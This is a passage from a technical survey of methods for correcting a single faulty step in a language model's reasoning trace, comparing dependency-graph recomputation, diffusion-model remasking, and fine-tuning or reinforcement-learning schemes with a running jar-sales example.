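Here x is the problem and y₁ to y_T are the steps. The model can only add to the end of a trace. If someone changes step 2, the probabilities for step 5 change too, even when step 5 has no logical connection to step 2. The formula has no way to mark the old step 5 as still good.

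To keep step 5, either a program has to paste the old text back in, or the model has to write it again token by token. Even a model that copies each step correctly 99% of the time would preserve all 18 steps that should stay the same in a 20-step trace in only about 83% of revisions.

Catching a faulty step at once means there are no later steps to preserve. In *SAFE* (2026), a system for answering questions from documents, an external verifier checks each step as soon as the model writes it. If the step is wrong, the verifier returns a diagnosis and guidance, and the model revises the step before going on. But when a reviewer reads a finished trace, or learns the true breakage rate a week later, the later steps already exist. Then either a program outside the model must keep track of the steps, or the model must be able to rewrite text in the middle of the trace.

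### Recomputing only what depends on the fault

With a dependency graph, a program decides which steps to rewrite and calls an ordinary model for one step at a time. The stored links do the same job as the recorded reasons in Doyle's truth maintenance system. The procedure is:

1. Number the steps. For each one, record its content, the operation that produced it and the earlier steps it uses.
2. Replace the flagged step with the corrected version and mark it as changed.
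3. Go through the later steps in order, leaving alone any step that uses no changed step.
4. If a step does use a changed step, have the model recompute it from the problem and the current versions of the steps it uses.
5. Compare the result with the old step. If the content differs, store the new version and mark it as changed. If the content is the same, keep the old wording and leave it unmarked.

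The program works in order, so everything a step uses is final before the program reaches that step, and no step needs recomputing more than once. The last rule stops the recomputation along any branch where the correction makes no difference. The table shows this on the jar trace, with two steps added at the end.

| Step | Uses | What the program does | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1: jars shipped | the problem | Leaves it alone | 96 |
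| S2: jars broken | S1, the breakage rate | Replaces it | 24 becomes 12 |
| S3: jars sold | S1, S2 | Recomputes 96 − 12 | 72 becomes 84 |
| S4: takings | S3 | Recomputes 84 × 5 | 360 becomes 420 |
| S5: shipping | the problem | Leaves it alone | 120 |
| S6: profit | S4, S5 | Recomputes 420 − 120 | 240 becomes 300 |
| S7: the trader makes a profit | S6 | Recomputes it | no change |
| S8: so the trader will repeat the order | S7 | Leaves it alone | no change |

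The program calls the model four times, for S3, S4, S6 and S7. The same rules handle an illegal inference. In the x² = 5x example, the work stops at a step that adds the solutions but continues past one that multiplies them.

When the model recomputes a step, its prompt should leave out the old result, which is needed only for the comparison in rule 5. Cheng and colleagues found that wrong drafts bias later attempts towards similar answers.

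### Recording what each step uses

A model can write the links between steps itself. In *DAG-Math*, Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026) propose a format in which the model gives each step's justification, the earlier steps it uses and its conclusion. The steps then form a directed acyclic graph, whose links point one way and never form a loop. The researchers built 2,894 reference graphs for mathematics problems by prompting models in three stages.

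The main example is to count the whole numbers k from −300 to 300 for which the equation 2 log(x − 1) = log k has exactly one real solution. The equation rearranges to (x − 1)² = k, so x = 1 ± √k. The logarithms require x > 1 and k > 0, which rules out 1 − √k and leaves one solution for each k from 1 to 300, so the answer is 300. One faulty trace keeps both roots, which wrongly gives two solutions for every k and a final answer of 0.

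If a reviewer flags the claim about two solutions, the graph limits the revision to that claim and the final count. But the faulty trace omits the condition that x must be greater than 1, so the correction must insert a step as well as replace one. The program must record the new step's links before it recomputes the count. Rules 1 to 5 work only if the old operations are still correct, so they need this extension whenever the fault is an omission.

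Zhang and colleagues call a trace logically closed if every step except the final answer supports some later step. They use this to judge finished solutions, but it is also an easy way to check the recorded links between steps. If no step in the jar trace lists S5 among its inputs, either no later step uses S5 or the record for S6 is incomplete. The check can miss an omission when several steps use the same input. S2 and S3 both use S1, so S1 would still pass if the record for S3 left it out.

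Harder problems had larger and sparser graphs with more branching. A correction in a sparse graph probably affects a smaller share of the steps, which would make the method most useful on hard problems. Zhang and colleagues did not revise any traces, so they did not test this.

### Missing and spurious links

An error in the record can spoil a correction even if the model makes no mistakes. The table shows what happens to the jar trace after the correction to S2.

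| Error in the links | What happens | Profit in S6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | The program recomputes S3, S4 and S6 | 300 |
| S4 does not list S3 | S4 stays at 360 and the program never reaches S6 | 240 |
| S5 wrongly lists S3 | The program also recomputes S5 | 300 if S5 comes out at 120 again |

The missing link leaves a stale step, so the trace now gives the income from 84 jars at 5 each as 360 instead of 420. The spurious link usually wastes one call to the model, but any needless recomputation can also introduce an error into a correct step. For example, a model told that shipping depends on the jars sold might charge for only the 10.5 boxes that 84 jars would fill. S5 would then fall to 105, and the profit would rise to 315.

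If it is unclear whether a step depends on an earlier one, including the link is safer. In the extreme case, every step would list all the earlier ones, and the program would recompute everything after the fault, much as it does when it cuts a trace back.

Ding and Shang (2026), in *Learning to Formulate*, prove that selective rechecking is safe under certain conditions. Their system designs chips and the software that runs on them, and it stores computer-checked proofs about the designs in a dependency graph. After a change, it rechecks the altered items and everything that depends on them, directly or indirectly, and keeps the rest. Every proof it keeps or newly accepts is valid under the revised assumptions, provided that:

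- the graph has no loops
- the record of dependencies is complete
- the system rechecks every affected item against its revised statement and context
- the system accepts an item only after accepting everything it rests on, apart from the starting assumptions.

A prose trace is most likely to fail the second condition. The theorem allows superfluous links, which is a reason to include a link when in doubt. The third condition is also a stronger assumption for prose, because a model that recomputes a step is less reliable than a proof checker.

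Ding and Shang recheck all the dependants, so their rule does not include stopping early. Stopping at a step that came out unchanged is safe as long as later steps use only that step's content. If S8 instead referred to "the calculation above", it would depend on the steps that led to the conclusion, and the program would need a link from S8 to those steps.

Some corrections don't require rechecking earlier results, because those results remain valid. Ding and Shang show that a result proved for every design under one set of constraints still holds when the constraints get tighter, if nothing else changes. Likewise, a step that is valid for every x above 0 remains valid if feedback restricts x to values above 1.

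In a five-step chain of proofs about matrix multiplication, reusing old proofs cut the number of queries to the proof solver from 92 to 27 and made checking 2.51 times faster. Each new step built on unchanged ones, so most of the old proofs could be reused. On seven edits that an AI agent made to existing programs, checking was only 1.25 times faster. Correcting an early step of a trace is more like the agent's edits, so the saving may be similarly modest.

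### Evidence from computer-checked proofs

*ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do and colleagues, 2025) uses a dependency graph to translate ordinary written proofs into Lean, a language for writing proofs in which a computer checks every step. One model extracts the steps and the links between them, and a program rejects graphs that contain loops or unused steps. Another stage turns each step into a separate lemma, a small theorem that may use only the premises the graph lists for it. In the final stage, a model proves the lemmas.

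Without this restriction, a prover can bypass steps in the written proof. In one written proof, the third lemma followed from the second. When the researchers let the system ignore the graph, it proved the third lemma from the first, without using the second. The Lean proof was valid, but its dependencies no longer matched those in the written proof. If a reviewer later found an error in the second lemma, a program using the Lean dependencies would leave the third unchanged, even though the written argument for it relied on the second.

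On 184 undergraduate problems, ProofFlow scored 0.545 out of 1, compared with 0.123 for translating each proof in one go and 0.072 for translating one step at a time with all earlier steps as premises. A step earns credit only if it compiles and uses the right premises, and earns more the better it keeps the original meaning. The comparison favours ProofFlow because the scoring automatically counts its premises as right, while a language model checks those of the other methods.

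Lean can also expose missing links, because a prover will usually fail if a lemma's listed premises are not enough to prove it. A developer could run a similar test on prose by asking a model to derive each step from only the steps listed as its premises. If the model can't, the list may be missing a premise. The test takes one model call per step, and the developer can run it before any correction arrives.

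Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Sorry to QED*, use a graph to repair proofs that Lean has rejected. Their program, MathEye, replaces the block around a failing fragment with a placeholder and keeps the rest of the proof. If the error persists, it tries the next larger block. Many of the resulting gaps depend on one another. MathEye uses the graph to choose a small set of claims that would be enough to complete the proof, and asks a mathematician whether each one holds.

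In one proof about an odd function f with a continuous derivative, the model had not shown that f(0) = 0 or applied the fundamental theorem of calculus. Both steps were needed to prove a single lemma, that f(x) is the integral of f′ from 0 to x. MathEye's questioning covered only this lemma.

Across 30 graduate-level theorems, this selection cut the number of questions from 416 to 187. Mathematics students answered a median of five questions per theorem in about three minutes. MathEye completed 28 of the proofs, while five automated systems together completed nine, even with repeated error messages from Lean. The drop in questions is better evidence for the graph than the difference in completed proofs. MathEye's proofs assumed claims that the students had confirmed, so people did part of the work, and none of the five automated systems is among the strongest models of late 2026.

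Links between steps were missing even in Lean, because a placeholder replaces the text that would have named the premises. In one small example, the draft derived 1 + a ≤ 1 + b as an intermediate fact, but had a placeholder where it would have used that fact to prove the theorem, which was the same inequality. MathEye inferred the link by matching the two statements. It also has a library of rules for less obvious cases, such as the rule that a continuous function is integrable on a closed interval. Everyday reasoning has no comparable library, though a model could suggest links for a person to confirm.

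### Relying on a prompt alone

Yoo (2025), in *Co-CoT*, tries to get the same behaviour without a graph or a separate program. The prompt tells the model to number its steps, let the user edit any of them, and "only modify what logically depends on the user's change". Yoo reports no measurements. In the worked example, the model listed nine steps for treating minority dialects fairly, and the user revised step 4, on the sources of disparities. The model then rewrote all five later steps, including those on consulting affected communities and publishing documentation, which hardly depend on step 4. Without recorded links between steps, neither the user nor a program could check whether the model had followed its instruction.

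### Models that fill in blanks

Masked diffusion language models can fill in text in any order. The model starts with a response made entirely of blanks, called masks. In each pass, it predicts the missing tokens from the text on both sides and fills in its highest-confidence predictions, until no blanks remain. Developers train it by hiding a random share of the tokens in ordinary text and having it restore them. In principle, a program could mask S2 and have the model fill it in again while S5 stays visible and unchanged.

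Oh, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning When Diffusion Language Models Should Regenerate* that, in practice, standard decoding never revisits a token once the model has filled it. When the model fills several tokens in the same pass, it can't base any of them on the others, so mistakes are a particular risk. Some developers have therefore added a correction rule.

Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *LLaDA2.1*, let the model overwrite its own tokens. After each pass, it considers every token it has already filled. Let xᵢ be the current token at position i and vᵢ the model's top candidate for that position. Then

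replace xᵢ with vᵢ if vᵢ ≠ xᵢ and P(vᵢ | current text) > τ

where τ is a confidence threshold. The 100-billion-parameter version averaged 73.5 over a wide range of benchmarks in its quality mode, compared with 72.4 for its predecessor, which lacked this rule. In its fast mode, it scored 72.3 and filled 5.9 tokens per pass instead of 3.1. The new model had also been through extra reinforcement learning, so the rule may not account for the whole difference.

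LLaDA2.1 still writes from left to right in blocks, typically of 32 tokens, and by default it edits only the current block. A block holds two or three short steps, so the model probably could no longer edit S2 by the time it wrote S5. An optional setting lets the model go back and edit earlier blocks, which improved scores in the fast mode but made it slightly slower.

### Replacing a token or blanking it

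Direct replacement needs a confident alternative. In *Targeted Remasking*, Yao (2026) gives the example "He felt very purple." The smaller, 16-billion-parameter LLaDA2.1 gave "purple" a probability of 0.00002, but its best alternatives, "sad" and "happy", had only 0.12 and 0.11. Neither reached the threshold of 0.5, so "purple" stayed. Yao's rule does not need an alternative:

turn xᵢ back into a blank if P(xᵢ | current text) < τ

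The model fills the blank in a later pass. Until then, the blank distorts the model's predictions for the rest of the text less than a wrong word would. Yao gave the model the sentence "I went to [X] and visited the [blank] Tower". When X was "France", the model predicted "Eiffel" with probability 0.97. When X was left blank, that probability was still 0.82. When X was "Japan", the model predicted "Tokyo" with probability 0.91.

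*Remask, Don't Replace* (Yao, 2026) separates the choice of which tokens to correct from what the model does with them. Without correction, the model scored 86.6% on 1,319 GSM8K problems.

| Which tokens to correct | Replace them | Blank them and predict again |
|---|---|---|
| Those with a confident alternative | 89.5% | 89.8% |
| Those with a low probability | 89.4% | 91.1% |
| Random ones, at the most expensive setting | not tested | 91.3% |

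Blanking low-probability tokens was the better of the two targeted methods, but random blanking did just as well when the model could repeat it often enough. Random blanking took 2.88 passes per token, compared with 0.58 for low-probability blanking. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from predicting tokens again when more of the text is filled in, and good targeting mainly reduces the number of passes needed.

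With the settings fixed, blanking beat replacement on 15 of 17 benchmarks, by up to 3.7 percentage points, but it used 2.0 to 3.1 times as many passes. Blanking gave no clear gain on two models that had not been trained in correction.

The gains depend heavily on the test setup. On CMATH, a set of Chinese primary school problems, *Targeted Remasking* reports a rise from 82.3% to 88.3%, while *Remask, Don't Replace* reports 92.3% for replacement and 92.4% for blanking. Both papers used the same model but different software and thresholds. The gain in *Targeted Remasking* came almost entirely from answers that the model had worked out correctly but miswrote, such as 188 instead of 18. These cases fell from 155 to 91, while reasoning errors went from 39 to 38. This is the most relevant result for localised revision, because targeted feedback mostly addresses reasoning errors.

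Better training helps the editor leave correct text alone. LLaDA2.1 learned to edit by restoring tokens that its developers had replaced at random, but its own mistakes are more plausible than random words. In *Self-Generated Error Training for Token Editing in Diffusion Language Models*, Yao (2026) trained the model on its own mistakes instead, while keeping a term in the training objective for leaving correct tokens unchanged. Accuracy on CMATH rose from 82.3% to 87.8%, and edits per problem fell from 11.9 to 7.5. Most of the accuracy gain again came from repairing final numbers, and the model still solved 9 of 30 competition problems.

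### Giving a diffusion model an outside flag

LLaDA2.1 and Yao's variants all use the model's own confidence to choose what to correct. That would probably not help with the jar trace, where "a quarter" is a plausible breakage rate and every later figure is consistent with it. Several systems that Oh and colleagues mention use an external process reward model, which gives a score but no reasons.

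Their own experiment comes closest to targeted feedback. They trained a diffusion model on four-by-four Sudoku puzzles and took 77 that it had failed. A program with access to the solutions blanked only the wrong cells and had the model fill them again. This repaired only six puzzles. When the researchers blanked a single wrong digit, the model still gave that digit an average probability of 0.87, because the surrounding text supported it. Also blanking the reasoning written after the first error raised the number of repaired puzzles to 13, or 15 with the best choice for each puzzle.

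The same thing would happen in the jar trace. If a program blanked only the 24 in S2, the text would still have 96 jars shipped and 72 sold, and 24 is the only number that fits. The program would also have to blank S3, S4 and S6, which a dependency graph could identify. The Sudoku model was also told only where its errors were, not the right values. A reviewer who knows the right value could have the program write 12 into S2, then keep S2 and S5 fixed while the model refilled S3, S4 and S6. None of these experiments tried that combination.

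Oh and colleagues trained a verifier to score the text after each 32-token block. If the score is low, the model writes four alternatives for the whole block and keeps the best-scoring version. This raised average accuracy on five mathematics and programming benchmarks from 35.3% to 43.4%, but used 1.9 to 3.5 times as much computation. The verifier doesn't need to locate the error within the block, but rewriting the whole block discards any sound steps in it.

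### Which structure suits which task

A dependency graph is the better choice for calculations, formal proofs and plans whose steps list what they use. It works with any model, including proprietary ones that outsiders can't modify. It is most worth the effort when a trace is long and people have already checked much of it. For a trace as short as the jar example, a strong model replying in dialogue would probably do as well.

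Rewriting in place is better for slips that don't affect the rest of the reasoning, such as a garbled digit, a wrong name or a broken format. It should also suit a sentence that must fit between two approved passages, because a diffusion model can use the text on both sides. The evidence so far gives little reason to use it for wrong assumptions or invalid inferences.

A graph suits code particularly well, but the results for blanking tokens in code are mixed. Yao found that scores on the programming benchmark HumanEval+ fell from 64% to 61% in one setup and rose from 76.8% to 80.5% in the other.

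Arguments in everyday prose are hard for both methods. In a medical opinion or a policy memo, the recorded links between steps will probably be incomplete, and a diffusion model may assign the wrong premise a high probability. The most practical approach is to have a model propose the links, include the doubtful ones, and, before changing anything, show the reviewer which steps the program will recompute.

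## Training on the corrected step alone

Most of the methods so far correct one trace and leave the model unchanged, so it may make the same mistake on the next problem. A developer can also train the model on corrected traces, which changes its weights (the numbers that determine what it writes).

Such training can aim to stop the model from making the fault, so that it writes the right breakage rate in S2 the first time, or to teach it to respond well when someone flags the fault, ideally with a localised revision. A model could get better at avoiding the fault without getting better at responding to feedback. Most methods that train on a corrected step aim to prevent faults, and their developers measure how often the model goes wrong rather than how well it revises.

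Klissarov, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, pursue the second aim. A student model attempts a problem, and a teacher model, which can see the solution, comments on the mistake without revealing the answer. The student tries again, up to a fixed number of turns, and receives a reward only if it gets the right answer. After Gemini 2.5 Flash was trained this way on mathematics alone, its average score on three tests of other skills, taken with a teacher's help, rose from 31.9% to 38.9%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single attempts left the average at 31.9%. On one problem, the untrained model twice repeated its wrong answer exactly after the teacher had pointed to the faulty assumption, while the trained model used the teacher's comments and solved the problem. Because the reward depends only on the answer, a complete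 rewrite receives the same reward as a local revision.

*Reason, Reward, Refine* (2026) describes a more targeted version for small physics models. The feedback identifies the first wrong step and the type of error, and the reward is larger when the first error occurs later. The method still doesn't penalise a model for changing correct steps.

### How the loss selects tokens

In fine-tuning, a program adjusts a model's weights to make chosen tokens in a training text more probable. The loss measures how improbable those tokens currently are. *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) gives a form of it with a switch for each token:

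L = −Σ mₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the problem, yₜ is the token at position t, and mₜ is 1 if that token counts towards the loss and 0 otherwise. A counted token adds about 3.0 to the loss if its probability is 0.05, and about 0.7 if its probability is 0.5. A token with mₜ = 0 stays in the context and can influence later predictions, but the model is not trained to write it.

Setting the switches is a form of credit assignment, which means working out which steps made an attempt succeed or fail. Penalising the whole faulty jar trace also makes the model less likely to write S1 and S5, which were right. If a method instead imitates a whole corrected trace, it mostly trains the model on tokens it would have written anyway.

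In *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, the training text contains a first answer, a critique and, if the answer is wrong, a revision. The training loss includes the critique and revision but leaves out a wrong first answer. When the first answer is right, the text ends after the critique, which teaches the model to stop instead of revising a correct answer.

### Edit-based training

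Yakovleva, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs to Follow Reasoning Instructions with Minimal Edits*, train a model on very short corrections to its own traces. The procedure is:

1. The model responds to a prompt that includes an instruction about how to reason.
2. An editor, which can be a script or another model, finds the first place where the trace breaks the instruction.
3. The editor replaces the shortest span that repairs the violation.
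4. The model continues from the corrected text.
5. The editor checks the continuation and makes another edit if necessary, up to ten in all. If the trace still breaks the instruction, the researchers discard it.
6. Training makes the replaced spans more probable.

Replaced spans average fewer than two tokens. In one example, the prompt tells the model to reason in Chinese and answer in English. The model starts reasoning in English, so the editor substitutes a little Chinese and lets it continue, repeating this until the model keeps reasoning in Chinese by itself. The model then writes its final answer in Chinese, and one last edit switches it to English.

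The loss on the edits is

L_edit = average of −log π(y\* | s)

where s is the prompt and everything in the trace up to the violation, y\* is the replacement span, and π is the probability the model assigns. The prefix is only context. The text that the model writes after an edit is not a target either, but a second term in the loss penalises the model if its probabilities there move away from those of the original model. The two terms have equal weight.

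In the offline version, the researchers collect edits to the original model's traces once and train on that fixed set. In the online version, they keep collecting edits as the model changes, so training addresses its current mistakes.

They tested both versions with Qwen3-32B on ReasonIF, a benchmark of six instructions about the form of a trace, such as writing only in capitals, using no commas or staying under a word limit. They compared the two versions with imitation of full traces and with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that here rewarded a whole trace if it obeyed the instruction.

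| Training | Follows ReasonIF instructions | Follows new kinds of instruction | Right answers on IMO-AnswerBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2% | 61% |
| Imitating the offline version's edited traces in full | 40% | 5% | 61% |
| Imitating GPT-5's full responses | 92% | 63% | 43% |
| GRPO | 64% | 30% | 60% |
| Edits, offline | 87% | 68% | 57% |
| Edits, online | 97% | 34% | 59% |

IMO-AnswerBench is a set of 400 olympiad-level mathematics problems, which the models attempted without any instruction about their reasoning. It tests whether the training damaged their mathematical ability, which it was not meant to change. Training Qwen3 to copy GPT-5 damaged that ability badly, and the researchers attribute this to the mismatch between the two models' ways of reasoning.

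The offline version, which trains on the edits alone, more than doubled compliance compared with imitating the same edited traces in full. If the editor replaced ten tokens in a 2,000-token trace, full imitation would train the model on all 2,000, including 1,990 it wrote itself.

The original model never reasoned in JSON, a structured data format, when asked to, and GRPO never learned to either. The offline version reached 75% on that instruction and the online version 95%. GRPO learns from successes, and here the model had none, but an editor can supply a correction for every failure.

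Removing the second term in the loss barely changed the offline version's compliance on ReasonIF, which fell from 87% to 85%, but it cut compliance with new kinds of instruction from 68% to 30%. Training on the short edits was enough to teach the six trained instructions, but generalizing to unfamiliar ones also required keeping the rest of the model's writing stable.

All six instructions concern format or procedure. A trace can be entirely in capitals and have no commas but still contain a wrong assumption, such as that a quarter of the jars break. Scripts can find many violations of the instructions, and the repair is usually obvious. A wrong assumption or an invalid inference is harder to find, and two tokens may not be enough to fix it. Yakovleva and colleagues leave correcting faulty logic to future work.

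They ran one test that comes closer to it. They taught the model to draft a response, review the draft against a constraint such as a forbidden word, and revise it if the review found a violation. The editor corrected mistaken reviews and added missing ones. For single constraints of the kinds used in training, the share of responses that met the constraint rose from 85% to 96%. For other kinds, it fell from 93% to 91%, which could be chance.

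The model was still poor at noticing its own faults. Of 631 first drafts that broke a constraint, it flagged and revised only 18%, and 62% of those revisions succeeded, so it repaired about one faulty draft in nine. Flags from an outside reviewer could help a great deal, since the model usually fixed the problems it found. The researchers did not test this, and they trained the model only once.

### Replacing one step in a mathematical solution

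*InT* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2026), short for intervention training, had already applied a similar idea to mistakes in mathematics. Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model, writes a wrong solution. The same model then compares it with a reference solution, looks for the first wrong step and writes a single replacement step. Checking a solution against a correct one is easier than solving the problem, so the model can often fix a mistake in a problem it could not have solved alone. The researchers discard any replacement that gives away the final answer.

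To test whether the replacement steps worked, the researchers took 334 competition problems that the model had failed in all 128 attempts and had it continue 32 times from each of several starting points.

| Starting point | Right answers | Problems solved at least once |
|---|---|---|
| The problem alone | 0.10% | 40 |
| The sound steps before the error | 0.07% | 31 |
| The sound steps and the original wrong step | 0.07% | 29 |
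| The sound steps and the replacement | 1.56% | 80 |
| The sound steps and a replacement written without the reference solution | 0.17% | 47 |

The percentages and counts in the upper rows are hard to reconcile. If the model solved 29 problems at least once in 32 attempts each, at least 0.27% of its answers must have been right, so the 22-fold improvement that Yang and colleagues report is doubtful. The rise from 29 solved problems to 80 still supports the same conclusion.

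Retrying from the correct steps did not help. Samanta and colleagues found that resampling worked much better from an error-free prefix, but they did not select problems for being too hard for the model. When a model always fails a problem, it tends to go wrong again at the same difficult point. The replacement step supplies an idea that the model was missing, and most of its value came from the reference solution. A larger model from the same family wrote better replacements, which led to solutions for 101 of the problems.

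The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the replacements. They tried several choices of which text should carry the loss, using 235 problems.

| Text that carries the loss | Problems solved | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| The sound steps and the replacement | 202 | 7.71% |
| The same, including replacements that never led to a right answer | 196 | 5.06% |
| The replacement alone | 162 | 2.87% |
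| The sound steps, the replacement and the continuation | 111 | 2.31% |

Training on the continuation nearly halved the number of problems solved. Yang and colleagues had expected this, because copying one successful ending could narrow the range of solutions a model tries. A narrower range can't be the whole explanation, since the share of right answers also fell by more than two-thirds. The length of the continuation may also have contributed. A replacement usually has fewer than 200 tokens and a full solution averages nearly 7,000, so when the continuation is long, the correction is only a small part of the loss, much as in the full imitation that Yakovleva and colleagues tested.

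Fine-tuning on the replacement steps prepares the model for ordinary reinforcement learning. The model can now solve some problems that it previously failed on every attempt, so it has successes to learn from. The table gives average scores on four sets of difficult mathematics problems held out of training. For two of the sets, a problem counts as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds.

| Training | Average score |
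|---|---|
| None | 25.1% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 32.0% |
| Imitating reference solutions, then reinforcement learning | 21.2% |
| Imitating the model's rewrites of its whole solutions, then reinforcement learning | 28.7% |
| InT, then reinforcement learning | 34.9% |

InT added about three points to what reinforcement learning achieved alone. The main result is a rise from 11.7% to 25.6% on 40 problems from IMO-AnswerBench, but reinforcement learning without InT reached 23.5%. The comparison with full rewrites is more relevant to localised revision. Training on one replaced step worked better than training on a whole new solution, and the model saw the reference solution in both cases.

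### Correcting a step after writing it

Edit-based training and InT both remove the mistake before training. Another approach leaves it in place and trains the model to correct it immediately.

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, studied this with small models trained from scratch on artificial arithmetic word problems. The usual mistake in these problems is to start calculating a quantity before working out the quantities it depends on. The researchers inserted such mistakes into the training solutions, each followed by a marker meaning "go back" and the right step. When they inserted mistakes at about half the steps, accuracy on the longest problems in one test rose from 78% to 94%. These models were trained on the same number of tokens as those given perfect solutions, and therefore on fewer problems.

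A model trained with mistakes inserted at one step in five went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, although training on mistakes might be expected to teach a model to make them. Turning off the loss on the inserted mistakes made little difference to accuracy, so the researchers concluded that doing so was unnecessary.

The result was different for a finished model that had seen only perfect solutions and was then fine-tuned with LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and needs little compute. The original model averaged 91.8% across the tests. After the smallest version of this fine-tuning, it averaged 85.2% when the loss included the wrong steps and 90.5% when it didn't, so a developer who fine-tunes a model this way should leave those steps out of the loss. The best version reached only 92.9%, while training from scratch with the same rate of mistakes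 reached about 96%.

Ye and colleagues also found that detecting a mistake was much easier than correcting it. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations identified with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to calculate. Yet having the model rewrite each step the classifier flagged raised accuracy on the longest problems only from 78% to 80%. Yakovleva and colleagues found a detection rate of just 18%, but their model had to find many kinds of violation by writing a review. The classifier had to detect only one kind of mistake, and it still caught only about 60% of the mistakes the model actually made.

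*Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) describes a more recent method for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. In the first stage, the model learns to prefer a correct step to a wrong one when the preceding steps are correct. In the second stage, the context already includes the wrong step, and the model learns to prefer a correction to what it would otherwise have written next.

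In the jar trace, the context would be S1 and the faulty S2, with 24 broken jars. The preferred continuation, c, says that the previous step is incorrect and gives the right figure of 12. The rejected continuation, w, is the old S3, in which the trader sells 72 jars. Let s be the problem and the context, π the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy from before this stage. Then

L = −log σ(β log [π(c | s) ÷ π₀(c | s)] − β log [π(w | s) ÷ π₀(w | s)])

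Each ratio measures how much more probable training has made a continuation. The function σ converts the difference between the ratios into a number from 0 to 1, and β sets how sensitive the loss is to that difference. The loss falls as the correction's ratio rises relative to that of the old S3. The subtraction in S3 is correct given S2, so the model is learning to stop and repair a false premise instead of reasoning correctly from it.

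Across seven models, average accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, rose modestly, by 0.9 percentage points after the first stage alone and 1.1 after both. Adding GPT-4o's explanations of the errors to the training text raised the total gain to 1.4 points, which fits the evidence from *Reasoning Jury* that explanations make feedback more useful.

Models that flagged more errors did not solve more problems. With Llama-3.1-8B, models trained with two earlier methods, LEMMA and S²R, flagged 50% and 55% of their wrong steps, compared with 33% for the new method. Their accuracy on MATH was 48.5% and 48.7%, below the untrained model's 50.4%, while the new method reached 51.0%. One problem asked how many passes a football team makes if each of 11 players passes to every other player three times. The model trained with LEMMA reached the correct total of 330, wrongly decided that it was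 inconsistent and answered 165.

### Why the methods train on different tokens

*CausalOPD* (Zhang, Wang and Liu, 2026), a third study of training from the first wrong step, makes almost the opposite choice to InT. Zhang, Wang and Liu trained Qwen3-8B to diagnose faults in ventilation systems, diagnose respiratory diseases and judge insider-trading cases. A larger model checks each step against a set of rules for the field and finds the first step that breaks a rule. The sound steps before it serve only as context, and the loss covers the repaired step and everything after it. Reinforcement learning then continues from the same point. The table compares how the choices would apply to the jar trace.

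| Method | S1 | Wrong S2 | Corrected S2 | S3 to S6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full imitation | Target | Absent | Target | Target |
| Edit-based training | Context | Absent | Target, but only the tokens that differ | Held close to the original model |
| InT | Target | Absent | Target | Absent |
| CausalOPD | Context | Absent, but the prompt names the broken rule | Target | Target |
| Step-level self-correction | Context | Context | Target, after a flag | Old S3 is the rejected alternative |

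InT and edit-based training differ in whether they train on the prefix. Yang and colleagues train on it because each replacement step is written for a particular line of reasoning. Fine-tuning changes how a model begins its solutions. If the model starts the jar problem differently, it may never reach the point where the new S2 applies, and it may make a new mistake on the way. Training on S1 as well makes the model more likely to reach that point.

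Edit-based training has less need to train on the prefix, for reasons the two papers imply but do not test. A rule such as "use no commas" applies at every point in every trace, so a correction learned after one prefix is useful after many others. The online version also collects new edits whenever the model's behavior changes, and the second term in the loss keeps the model close to its original way of writing. If edit-based training were applied to errors in logic, where a correction suits only a few prefixes, it might have to train on the prefix too.

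The two methods probably treat the continuation differently because their tasks differ. InT works on problems that the model almost never solves, and the reinforcement learning that follows depends on the model trying varied solutions. In CausalOPD, every trace goes from evidence to mechanism to conclusion, so once a step is right there are fewer sensible ways to finish. Zhang and colleagues did not test leaving the continuation out of the loss, so whether including it helped is unclear.

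Averaged over the three fields, every step was valid in 83.2% of traces with the full method, compared with 64.4% when reinforcement learning with the same rewards covered the whole response. Starting from a random step gave only 41% of the benefit of starting from the first wrong one. With the full method, 4.4% of right conclusions rested on faulty reasoning, compared with 9.2% for training on whole responses.

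These are errors of substance, such as drawing a conclusion that the evidence does not support, so the results are better evidence about illegal inferences than ReasonIF's are. But the results depend on finding the first wrong step almost perfectly. The checker matched the reference labels in 97–98% of faulty traces, partly because the model had to state its evidence, the rule it was using and its decision in separate fields. Models usually missed the first error in Yeadon and colleagues' physics solutions, so if the reasoning were in ordinary prose, a developer would often train the model to replace a correct step.

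For a small fine-tune, the evidence favours applying the loss to the corrected step and not to the wrong one. The loss should also cover the prefix when the correction makes sense only after that prefix. It is best to exclude the continuation from the loss on problems where the model still has to explore, and perhaps to add a restraining term like the one in edit-based training.

None of these methods teaches a model to preserve sound work after a fault. They all either discard the later steps or train before those steps exist, so the training examples never include a correct S5 that the model should keep. To teach that, each example would need the complete faulty trace, the reviewer's flag and the correct local revision. The loss could then fall on the new S2, S3, S4 and S6, with a smaller weight on copying S1 and S5 so that the many unchanged steps in a long trace don't outweigh the correction.

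## Reinforcement learning that uses feedback to locate blame

Training a model on corrected steps requires a person or a model to write the corrections, but reinforcement learning doesn't need them. The model writes its own attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more probable. The score is usually 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. This doesn't identify which steps led to the answer, so credit assignment requires other information.

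### One score for a whole attempt

The standard method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has the model attempt the same problem several times and compares the results. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Save the Good Prefix*, give the formula for an attempt's advantage, which sets how strongly training favours or discourages it:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's scores) ÷ standard deviation of the group's scores

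Here rᵢ is the score of attempt i. Training makes every token in an attempt more probable if the advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. A rule called clipping limits how much one update can change a token's probability.

Suppose a model works through the jar problem eight times. Four attempts reach the right profit of 300. The other four assume in S2 that a quarter of the jars break, and they report 240. The mean score is 0.5, so before scaling, the right attempts get an advantage of +0.5 and the wrong ones get −0.5. All six steps of a wrong attempt get −0.5, so training discourages S1 and S5, which are correct, as much as S2.

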